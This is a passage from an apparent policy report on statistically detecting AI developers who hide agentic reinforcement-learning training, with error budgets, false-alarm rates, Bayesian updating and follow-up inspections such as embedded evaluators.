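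| Smaller model | Larger model | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (98.4) | Llama 2 70B (113.6) | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (115.4) | Llama 3.1 70B (125.5) | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (125.5) | Llama 3.1 405B (129.0) | 3.5 | 5 |

The running example's 10²⁴ FLOP falls between the compute of the two models in the middle row, so 11 points per power of ten is a reasonable slope. The factor-of-2 margin on a documented compute figure is best read as about two standard errors, because the two ways of calculating compute typically disagreed by a factor of 1.4. A factor of 1.4 is 0.15 powers of ten, so the standard error from compute is 11 × 0.15, or about 1.7 points.

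The recipe error is much larger. Epoch AI's list has seven general-purpose models with 7 to 14 billion parameters released between April and July 2024. Their scores range from 109 to 122, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Scores for twelve models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters are more spread out, from 90 to 112, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points (leaving out one failure that scored 54). Some of this spread comes from test noise and differences in compute. The standard error of 5 points for the pretraining recipe is an assumption that falls between these two standard deviations.

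The declared post-training also adds uncertainty. Four pairs of models on the list appear to share a base model, with one of each pair trained to reason for longer. OpenAI's o1 scores 13.9 points above GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 6.6 above DeepSeek-V3, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B 5.7 above the ordinary version, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 1.0 above Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average gain is about 7 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The smaller gains may be partly because the weaker model in the pair had already learned some reasoning.

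A declaration of "RL on mathematics" also omits the length of the training. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the gains eventually levelled off, but Microsoft AI (2026) describes an RL recipe with long, log-linear improvement, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount. With a recipe like that, an outsider who doesn't know the length of the run can't set an upper limit on the expected gain.

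| Source of error | Standard error (ECI points) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.7 | Llama slope and a factor of 1.4 |
| Pretraining recipe | 5 | Assumed, from the spread among similar models |
| Declared post-training | 5 | Assumed, from the four pairs |
| Elicitation | 2 | Assumed, with the same software and token budget for every model |
| Test noise | 2 | Assumed, from Epoch AI's interval for phi-4 |
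| Total (s) | 7.8 | Square root of the summed squares |

Better compute records would improve this calculation only slightly, because the two recipe terms make up about four fifths of s². Knowing the compute perfectly would reduce s only from 7.8 to 7.6. Doubling the compute error, as when an outsider has to guess the model's size, would raise s to about 8.3.

Having a regulator repeat the declared recipe would help much more. If that cut the pretraining error to 2 points and the post-training error to 3 (both assumed), s would fall to about 4.9.

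The sum of squares is correct only if the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A developer with an unusually good recipe may also have put more work into the software and prompts that come with its model. If the correlation between recipe and elicitation errors is 0.5, s rises to 8.7.

The formula also leaves out bias, which shifts every prediction in the same direction. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models 6. Part of those gains comes from larger training runs, but a regulator with year-old reference models could easily predict several points too low for every honest developer it examines. Adding more reference models of the same age wouldn't reduce this bias.

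### Variation between training runs and noise in tests

Two runs of the same recipe differ because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. In the repeated RL runs by Khatri and colleagues, results varied by about 1.5 points either way. There seems to be no comparable public figure for large-scale agentic RL, where results may well vary more.

The budget above has no separate line for this variation between runs because the spread among other developers' models, most of which were trained once, already includes it. A regulator that repeats the declared recipe has to add it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the developer's run and the regulator's has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Averaging three repeats lowers that to 1.7, but no number of repeats can lower it below 1.5, because the developer trained its model only once.

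Test noise is easier to calculate. For a pass rate p on n independent questions, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that solves 40% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A model that solves half of METR's 228 tasks has a standard error of 3.3 points, and probably somewhat more, because a model tends to pass or fail related tasks together.

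The noise in ECI scores depends heavily on the model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.1 is 2.3 points wide, while Llama 3.1 8B's runs from 104.2 to 121.4, or about 17 points. Small open models are the natural references for a model like the running example's, but their scores are among the least certain. If test noise were 5 points instead of 2, s would be about 9. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

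Some of this noise cancels when models are compared on the same tests. Epoch AI's scores for three versions of GPT-4o are 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4, although each has an interval more than 6 points wide. If the errors were independent, these three scores would usually be several points apart. The outsider should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the difference between models directly.

### The smallest gain that would stand out

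If prediction errors follow a bell curve, 2% of models with accurately declared training will exceed their predicted score by more than 2.05 × s. In the running example, this makes the alarm threshold 16 points. At 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 16-point excess is equivalent to training with 28 times the declared compute.

A hidden gain of exactly 16 points would be detected only half the time, because the other errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. A gain has to be about 2.3 × s, or 18 points, to be detected 60% of the time, and 2.9 × s, or 23 points, to be detected 80% of the time.

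For comparison, o3's unexplained gain was 21 points on Anthropic's index, whose points aren't interchangeable with those in this budget. In the same calculation with Epoch AI's public scores, a line through GPT-4o (128.8) and GPT-4.5 (137.6) predicts 129.4 for a model with o3's loss. The actual score was 147.1, about 18 points higher.

If the developer had hidden all of that RL, the outsider wouldn't need the 5-point allowance for declared post-training, and s would be 6.0 instead of 7.8. The threshold would then be 12 points, and a gain of 18 points would produce a gap above it about four times in five.

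A smaller but still valuable gain could go undetected. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let OpenAI match GPT-4.5's overall performance with about $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. If cutting the cost tenfold is equivalent to increasing compute tenfold, the techniques were worth about 11 points. An outsider would miss a hidden gain of that size more than half the time, even if the developer had declared no RL.

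Declaring some RL makes hidden training much harder to detect. The declared RL raises the prediction, which leaves less of the gain unexplained. If a developer declared o1's training and hid the further RL behind o3, the excess would be only 4.4 points on the public index. The error is also wider, because the outsider doesn't know how much the declared RL should have added. With the threshold at 16 points, the chance of an alarm in this case is about 7%, compared with 2% for an honest developer.

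The declared RL can also be very broad. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. A developer with that many could accurately describe them as "mathematics, science and programming" even if a few hundred involved long tasks with tools.

All of these figures are for general ability, which agentic training improves least. The October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its public ECI score by 4.3 points, about half of s, while its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 15.6 percentage points.

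Agentic tests need a separate estimate of total error. When Pimpale and colleagues backtested predictions of a benchmark from a model's other scores, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points, including test noise. Combining that with an assumed 5 points for elicitation gives a total error of s = 8.4 points and a threshold of 17 points. A true gain would have to be about 24 points to be detected 80% of the time. Only two of the four published agentic recipes raised SWE-bench scores by more than the threshold.

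The total error may be even larger than this estimate, because the backtests included no agentic benchmarks. Still, Claude's upgrade is about 1.9 times s on SWE-bench and only 0.6 times s on the ECI. An outsider looking for agentic training with a limited testing budget would do better to test long tasks than to measure a general score more precisely.

### How often an honest developer would set off an alarm

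Zhang and colleagues base their capability boundaries on the actual spread of scores, so they don't need to assume a bell curve. About 2% of models with accurately declared training should exceed a 0.98 boundary, but with a coverage error of 2 points on newer models, the true share could be from 0% to 4%. Even on the models used to fit the curves, the share below the boundary was off by an average of 1.8 points across levels of compute.

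The 2% also applies to a random model from the leaderboard, where many entries are other people's fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models, including 633 of Llama 3 8B alone. A company with a professional post-training team should rank near the top of these models, so its chance of honestly exceeding the boundary is probably higher than 2%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true boundary could also be higher than their estimate if a type of recipe is underrepresented.

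Using several tests creates more chances for a false alarm. If an outsider applies a boundary on each of six independent tests, the chance that an honest model exceeds at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

If the true rate for each test is 4%, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 22%.

The six leaderboard tests aren't independent, since a few underlying components account for most of the variation in scores. That makes the combined rate lower than 11%, but no lower than the single-test rate of 2%. If the six tests behaved like three independent ones, the combined rate would be about 6%, or 12% at the higher single-test rate.

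An outsider could raise an alarm only when a model exceeds two boundaries. If the tests were independent, only 0.6% of honest models would do so, or 2.2% at the higher rate. Correlation between tests would raise these figures, because a model that is unusually good at one kind of reasoning is likely to exceed several related boundaries together. Alternatively, the outsider could keep the combined false-alarm rate at 2% by allowing each test only 0.33%. This would require estimating a score that one honest model in 300 exceeds, and few levels of compute have enough models for that.

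The number of models examined matters too. A regulator that checks 50 honest models a year, with one test each, should expect one false alarm a year at a 2% false-alarm rate and two at 4%.

### From an alarm to the probability of hidden training

The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm if the developer is honest. A regulator wants to know the chance that the developer is dishonest given an alarm. Calculating that also requires the prior, which is the share of developers that hide agentic training, and the detection rate, which is the share of those developers that the test would catch. Neither number is known, so the values here are invented.

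If 50 of 1,000 developers (5%) hide agentic training, a test with a 60% detection rate flags 30 of them. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it also flags 19 of the 950 honest developers, so a flagged developer has a 30 in 49 chance, or 61%, of having hidden training. With a 4% false-alarm rate, the test flags 38 honest developers, and the chance falls to 30 in 68, or 44%.

| Prior | After an alarm, 2% false alarms | After an alarm, 4% false alarms |
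|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 13% |
| 5% | 61% | 44% |
| 20% | 88% | 79% |

So even a coverage error of 2 percentage points in the boundaries can determine whether an alarm makes hidden training more likely than not. The prior probability of hidden training matters more, but there is no survey of tool-only developers from which to estimate it.

Six tests with a combined false-alarm rate of 11% would do worse than a single test. Even if they caught every dishonest developer, an alarm would mean only a 32% chance of hidden training.

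A 60% detection rate is reasonable in the running example for a hidden gain of about 18 points, roughly the whole effect of the RL behind o3. The rate would be far lower for a developer that declared most of its RL. At the 7% detection rate from the o1 and o3 example, an alarm would raise the probability of hidden training from 5% to only about 15%.

How fast the detection rate rises with the size of the gain depends on the tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a theoretical model of this. They treat an evaluation as a set of tests ordered by the level of capability that each can reveal, and take the highest level found as a lower bound on what the system can do. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the chance of noticing that a model at level y has crossed a threshold y* is:

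1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

With constant sensitivity, a model with a 60% detection rate would have a rate of 84% if it were twice as far above the threshold, and 37% if it were half as far. This applies only loosely to the running example, because Bova and colleagues assume that a test can miss a capability but never report one that the system lacks, whereas a residual can be wrong in either direction.

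With the same invented inputs, a result without an alarm lowers the probability of hidden training from 5% to 2%.

A second kind of evidence can change the probability of dishonesty a good deal, and the calculation is simplest in odds. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The test flags dishonest developers 30 times as often as honest ones (60% against 2%), so an alarm raises the odds to 30 to 19. Suppose a check on hardware records finds undeclared computing in 50% of dishonest cases and appears to find it in 10% of honest ones (these figures are also invented). A positive result then multiplies the odds by 5, to 150 to 19, which is a probability of 89%. If the first test's false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 2%, the final probability would be 80%.

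If the hardware check finds nothing, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.5/0.9, and the probability falls from 61% to 47%.

The multiplication is valid only if the two kinds of evidence are independent among honest developers and among dishonest ones. A second capability test is rarely independent of the first, because an unusually good recipe raises both scores. Suppose an honest developer that has set off the first alarm has a 25% chance of setting off the second, instead of 10%. A second alarm then only doubles the odds that the developer is dishonest, and the probability is 76% instead of 89%. Hardware records, a search of the training data or an employee's testimony would therefore be more useful than another benchmark, even if none of them were very accurate alone.

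### Fixing the prediction before the test

All these rates assume that the outsider chose the method before seeing the score. Otherwise, the outsider can produce or remove almost any gap with a few defensible choices.

For example, an outsider could base the running example's prediction on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 115.4, or on phi-4, which scored 131.0. Each used slightly less compute than the running example. After adjusting for that and adding 7 points for the declared RL, the outsider would predict 124 from Llama and 139 from phi-4. If the model scored 145, it would be 21 points above the first prediction, which exceeds the 16-point threshold, but only 6 above the second, which doesn't. Someone who already suspected the developer could choose Llama in good faith, perhaps because phi-4 was trained on other models' outputs.

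The outsider should therefore write down the compute estimate, reference models, tests, agent program, token budget, predicted score, s and threshold before running anything. The plan should also say how to handle failed runs and which result would end the inquiry. The outsider can file the plan with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that would expose any later change. Both options hide the threshold from the developer until the test is over.

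Zhang and colleagues fit a boundary on one period and check it on the next. An outsider could test the whole procedure the same way on developers whose training is well documented. The misses would give s directly, including any correlation between the errors, and would replace most of the assumed values in the budget above.

Checking a low false-alarm rate this way takes many models, however. If 50 honestly declared models produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 models without an alarm, and far fewer strong recent models are known to be free of agentic training. For now, any claim of a 2% false-alarm rate for this method relies on a statistical model of the errors rather than on test results.

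It is better to fix a rule for making the prediction than to fix a number, because a number can become outdated before the test. The break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss would have made any forecast written in January 2026 outdated. The rule might be to use every open model with documented training released within six months of the suspect model. The prediction then reflects changes in the field, and the outsider can't choose which models count.

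### The honest innovator

The hardest case is a developer that has found a much better way to train models, has told the truth about its compute, and won't explain the method because it is a trade secret. The gap between its model's predicted and actual capability is real, so more test questions, repeated runs and a better compute estimate would make an outsider more certain of the gap without revealing its cause.

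Mistral 7B probably came close to this. When Mistral AI released it in September 2023, it was far ahead of other models of its size. Epoch AI gives it a score of 111.8, about three standard deviations above the average for the other eleven models in that year's group (mean 95.4, standard deviation 5.2). Mistral AI didn't say how much text it used, but at the slope for Llama 2, explaining the gap by compute alone would take about twelve times as much compute. Agentic training was still rare in 2023, and better data and methods are a much more likely explanation. Under a tool-only rule, the model could still have set off an alarm.

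Because of innovators like this, the bell curve underestimates how often large errors occur. Suppose 3% of honest developers are innovators whose models always exceed the threshold, and the rest exceed it 2% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 5%. With the earlier prior and detection rate, the chance that an alarm reflects hidden training falls from 61% to 39%.

After a first alarm, further alarms from the same developer's successive models also add very little evidence of hidden training, because a developer that had found a better method would use it in all of them. An investigator who treated three such alarms as independent would wrongly put the odds of hidden training at more than 1,400 to 1.

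Checking whether the excess is mainly on long tasks partly solves this problem, since most pretraining innovations raise general scores too. The check fails if the innovation specifically improves performance on long tasks. For example, an architecture that tracks information better over hundreds of thousands of tokens would help with exactly the tasks that the outsider uses to detect agentic training.

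Waiting may be a better way to tell the two cases apart. Zhang and colleagues observe that other groups typically reproduce a broadly useful improvement. Google's Gemma 7B matched Mistral 7B's score five months after Mistral's release. Leads at the top of the field have also shortened. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but the next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months.

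Waiting has problems too. Competitors that openly use agentic training will soon match a secretly trained agent, so only a match by models without such training counts in the developer's favour. The suspect model would also be in use during the wait.

A regulator could instead spare most innovators by raising the threshold from 2.05 to 3 times s, or 23 points in the running example. But the chance of catching an 18-point hidden gain would fall from 60% to about 25%.

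## What a developer can influence and how a flagged gap is followed up

The outsider measures the released model independently, but bases the prediction on a declaration that the developer under suspicion wrote. The developer can raise the prediction and shrink the gap by claiming more training than it did, or by describing its training so broadly that almost any result would fit.

Vagueness alone is poor evidence of dishonesty, because honest developers also have reasons to be vague. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI hesitated before publishing its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

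An outsider can handle a vague declaration by predicting from both its narrowest and its most generous reading. Suppose the model in the running example would score 120 without RL, and the unspecified "RL on mathematics" could have added anywhere from 2 to 12 points. The two predictions are then 122 and 132, so a score of 140 is 18 points above the narrow one and 8 above the generous one. Only the narrow reading produces a flag under the previous section's 12-point threshold, which applies once the amount of declared RL is known. The outsider should therefore ask how long the RL lasted before drawing any conclusion.

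The released model may also be weaker than the developer's best one. In November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than any they had released. Delays between training and release can cause this even when a developer isn't hiding anything. But a tool-only developer could break its promise in a model that only its own staff use while keeping it in everything it sells, and no test of the public product would reveal the breach.

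### Which measures are cheap to distort

Kaplan's argument about gaming concerns a different rule, Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss. Under such a limit, a developer benefits from looking weaker than it is. As 机器之心 reports the argument, customers and employees don't pay for pretraining loss, so a developer can let it get worse at almost no commercial cost while the finished model stays just as good. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the limit makes any choice that happens to raise the loss more attractive. Making a model look weaker on an index such as the ECI would hurt the developer much more, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the score, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

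Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game a loss limit, and add that it may be unclear whether a given change in training counts as gaming. They still support a limit, partly because they think people would probably notice the worst cases.

The method in this report reverses the incentive on loss. A higher loss lowers the predicted score and widens the gap, so a developer that worsened its loss to stay under a limit would look more suspicious here, and the two checks would work well together. To narrow the gap, the developer would have to report a loss lower than the true one, and an inspector with the base model could check that figure.

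Kaplan's reasoning about finished products supports relying on general scores, because a tool's customers notice when its answers get worse. It gives much less reason to rely on scores for long tasks that involve using tools, because a tool-only developer doesn't sell that ability and would lose few sales over a poor score. Unfortunately, those scores best reveal agentic training. An outsider could include large jobs that a tool's customers do pay for, such as a long code change delivered in one answer, but nobody seems to have measured how much agentic training helps with those.

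Kaplan would combine several measures, which Faisal lists as a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also wants external auditors working at the companies to check the figures for models that the public can't use.

### Questions and tests from outside

The least intrusive response to a flag is to ask the developer for a fuller declaration. The inspector would ask for the number of RL attempts, their typical length, the kinds of task, the tools available, and any teacher models. A specific answer may explain the gap, and if it is false, later checks can disprove it more easily than a vague one. The inspector should ask before revealing which scores looked too high, so that the developer can't fit its answer to the gap. This step needs only the developer's cooperation or a legal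 power to demand information, and the European Commission already has such a power.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows what such an explanation can look like. The model scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, which raised the question of whether AI assistance had sped up the research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's answer that it had interviewed the people involved and credited human research. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive, and it gave outside reviewers more information. An honest innovator in the running example's position could do the same.

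Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a developer's refusal to answer either as grounds for presuming a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in itself. This seems fair only if the inspector can keep trade secrets confidential, since an honest developer with a valuable method would otherwise have good reason to refuse.

The inspector can also repeat the tests with other tasks, using only the access that any customer has. This is possible today, although new long tasks are expensive to write. If the excess disappears, leaked questions or some peculiarity of the first test probably caused it. If it remains, an unusually good recipe could still be the cause, because it would raise the new scores as well. The repeat also adds little evidence against noise, which was already an unlikely explanation for a 17-point gap, since two runs of a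 500-question test typically differ by about 3 points through chance.

The inspector also has to know whether the tested model is the deployed one. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's models, and think secure hardware could eventually confirm it.

Re-running the declared recipe at small scale tests the innovator's explanation more directly. It requires the training code, the settings, samples of the data and some chips. A regulator could afford to repeat the declared post-training, so cost is not the main obstacle. In the earlier error budget, repeating the whole recipe reduced the typical error from 7.8 to about 4.9 points. If the gap is still 16 points after the re-run, r rises from about 2 to 3.3. If the re-run shows that the recipe adds 10 points more than predicted, the gap shrinks to 6 points and r falls to 1.2.

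Researchers routinely re-run published training recipes, but no regulator appears to have re-run a developer's recipe to check a declaration. A small re-run can underestimate the capability that an honestly declared recipe produces at full scale, because some abilities appear abruptly with scale and larger models tend to gain more from RL.

### Compute accounts and training records

Compute accounts would show whether the declared work adds up to everything the developer's chips did. They would be far too coarse to reveal the hidden stage imagined earlier, with its million attempts averaging 50,000 tokens. At 40% utilisation, that stage takes about 4,000 H100-hours, or four hours on a thousand chips. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for uses of thousands of chips over several months, and even the running example's entire pretraining run is smaller than that.

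A hidden stage is much easier to find in records of what the model practised on. Suppose the declared mathematics RL took 1.6 million attempts, the number Cheng and colleagues used. The hidden stage would be equal to 0.6% of the declared compute but make up 38% of all attempts. An inspector who read ten attempts chosen at random from complete records would find at least one agentic attempt 99% of the time. Even if only 1% of the attempts were agentic, a random sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time.

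Both calculations assume that nobody removed records before the inspector arrived. Compute accounts could expose a large omission, but not one this small. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their company-wide log isn't robust enough even to verify a slowdown.

Baker and colleagues discuss re-running parts of the declared work to check whether the records are genuine, as do Scher and Thiergart. Rival countries would need a data centre that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting records designed to fool a partial re-run is still an open problem. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A national regulator with a legal right to enter the building could read code and logs now. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors of a loss limit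 to do this, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had obscured.

### Interviews and evaluators inside the company

Interviews can reveal work that is missing from the records. They require access to staff and protection for those who speak, but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and well supported by precedent. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

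Hidden training is more likely to be revealed when more employees know about it. If ten employees know and each has a 10% chance of revealing it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 65%. With three employees, it is 27%. These chances are lower if the employees coordinate their answers. A large programme with hundreds of specially built tasks would be hard to keep within a group of three, but a short run with existing tasks might not be.

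The most intrusive option is to place independent evaluators inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise while the developer is building the model or using it internally. An evaluator with access to checkpoints and RL attempts could see directly whether the developer was training an agent, even if it never released the model.

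This has existed in an early form since autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic won't publish commercially sensitive information about compute and training, but it says evaluators can examine such information and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving four organisations. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date and can sample its checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, and monitoring records. METR will therefore have nearly all the material needed to check a tool-only declaration, but it will be looking for misaligned behaviour, and only in that run. The other assignments are also limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded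 Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that a gap exists.

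Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. For these reasons, Gyges rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The objection about authority is strongest when an evaluator has to enforce a rule. An evaluator who only has to report whether a developer did agentic training could still be useful without enforcement powers, provided the public learns when a company withdraws access. The social ties are a problem in either case, because they could affect what an evaluator looks for and reports.

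Both companies openly build agents, so none of these arrangements tests a tool-only promise, though they could be adapted fairly easily to do so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and "we did no agentic training" is much more precise than most such claims.

### Choosing whom to inspect or deciding who broke the rule

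There is a strong case for using the method only to choose whom to inspect. In the invented example of 1,000 developers, inspecting the 49 that the test flagged would expose 30 of the 50 violators if the inspections were reliable, while inspecting 49 at random would expose two or three. A false alarm would take some of an honest developer's time and require some disclosure, but it wouldn't lead to a penalty based on an error rate that nobody has measured.

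But if a gap never counts as evidence, a developer can refuse every follow-up and leave the inspector with nothing usable. A gap is also informative, especially once a re-run has ruled out the declared recipe as the cause. A reasonable compromise is to require a flagged developer to answer questions and admit inspectors, and to count an unexplained gap alongside independent evidence such as training records or testimony. The gap alone shouldn't be enough for a penalty, because a developer keeping an innovation secret could produce the same gap.

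An inspector who uses the gap in both ways has to avoid counting it twice. In the same example, a flag raises the probability of hidden training to 61%. If the inspector starts from 61% and then counts the same flag as new evidence, the probability rises to 98%, although the inspector has learned nothing new.

A regulator could also use inspections to measure the method's error rates, which are unknown. It would learn how many flags were false by following up every one, and it could estimate how many violators the test had missed by inspecting some unflagged developers at random.
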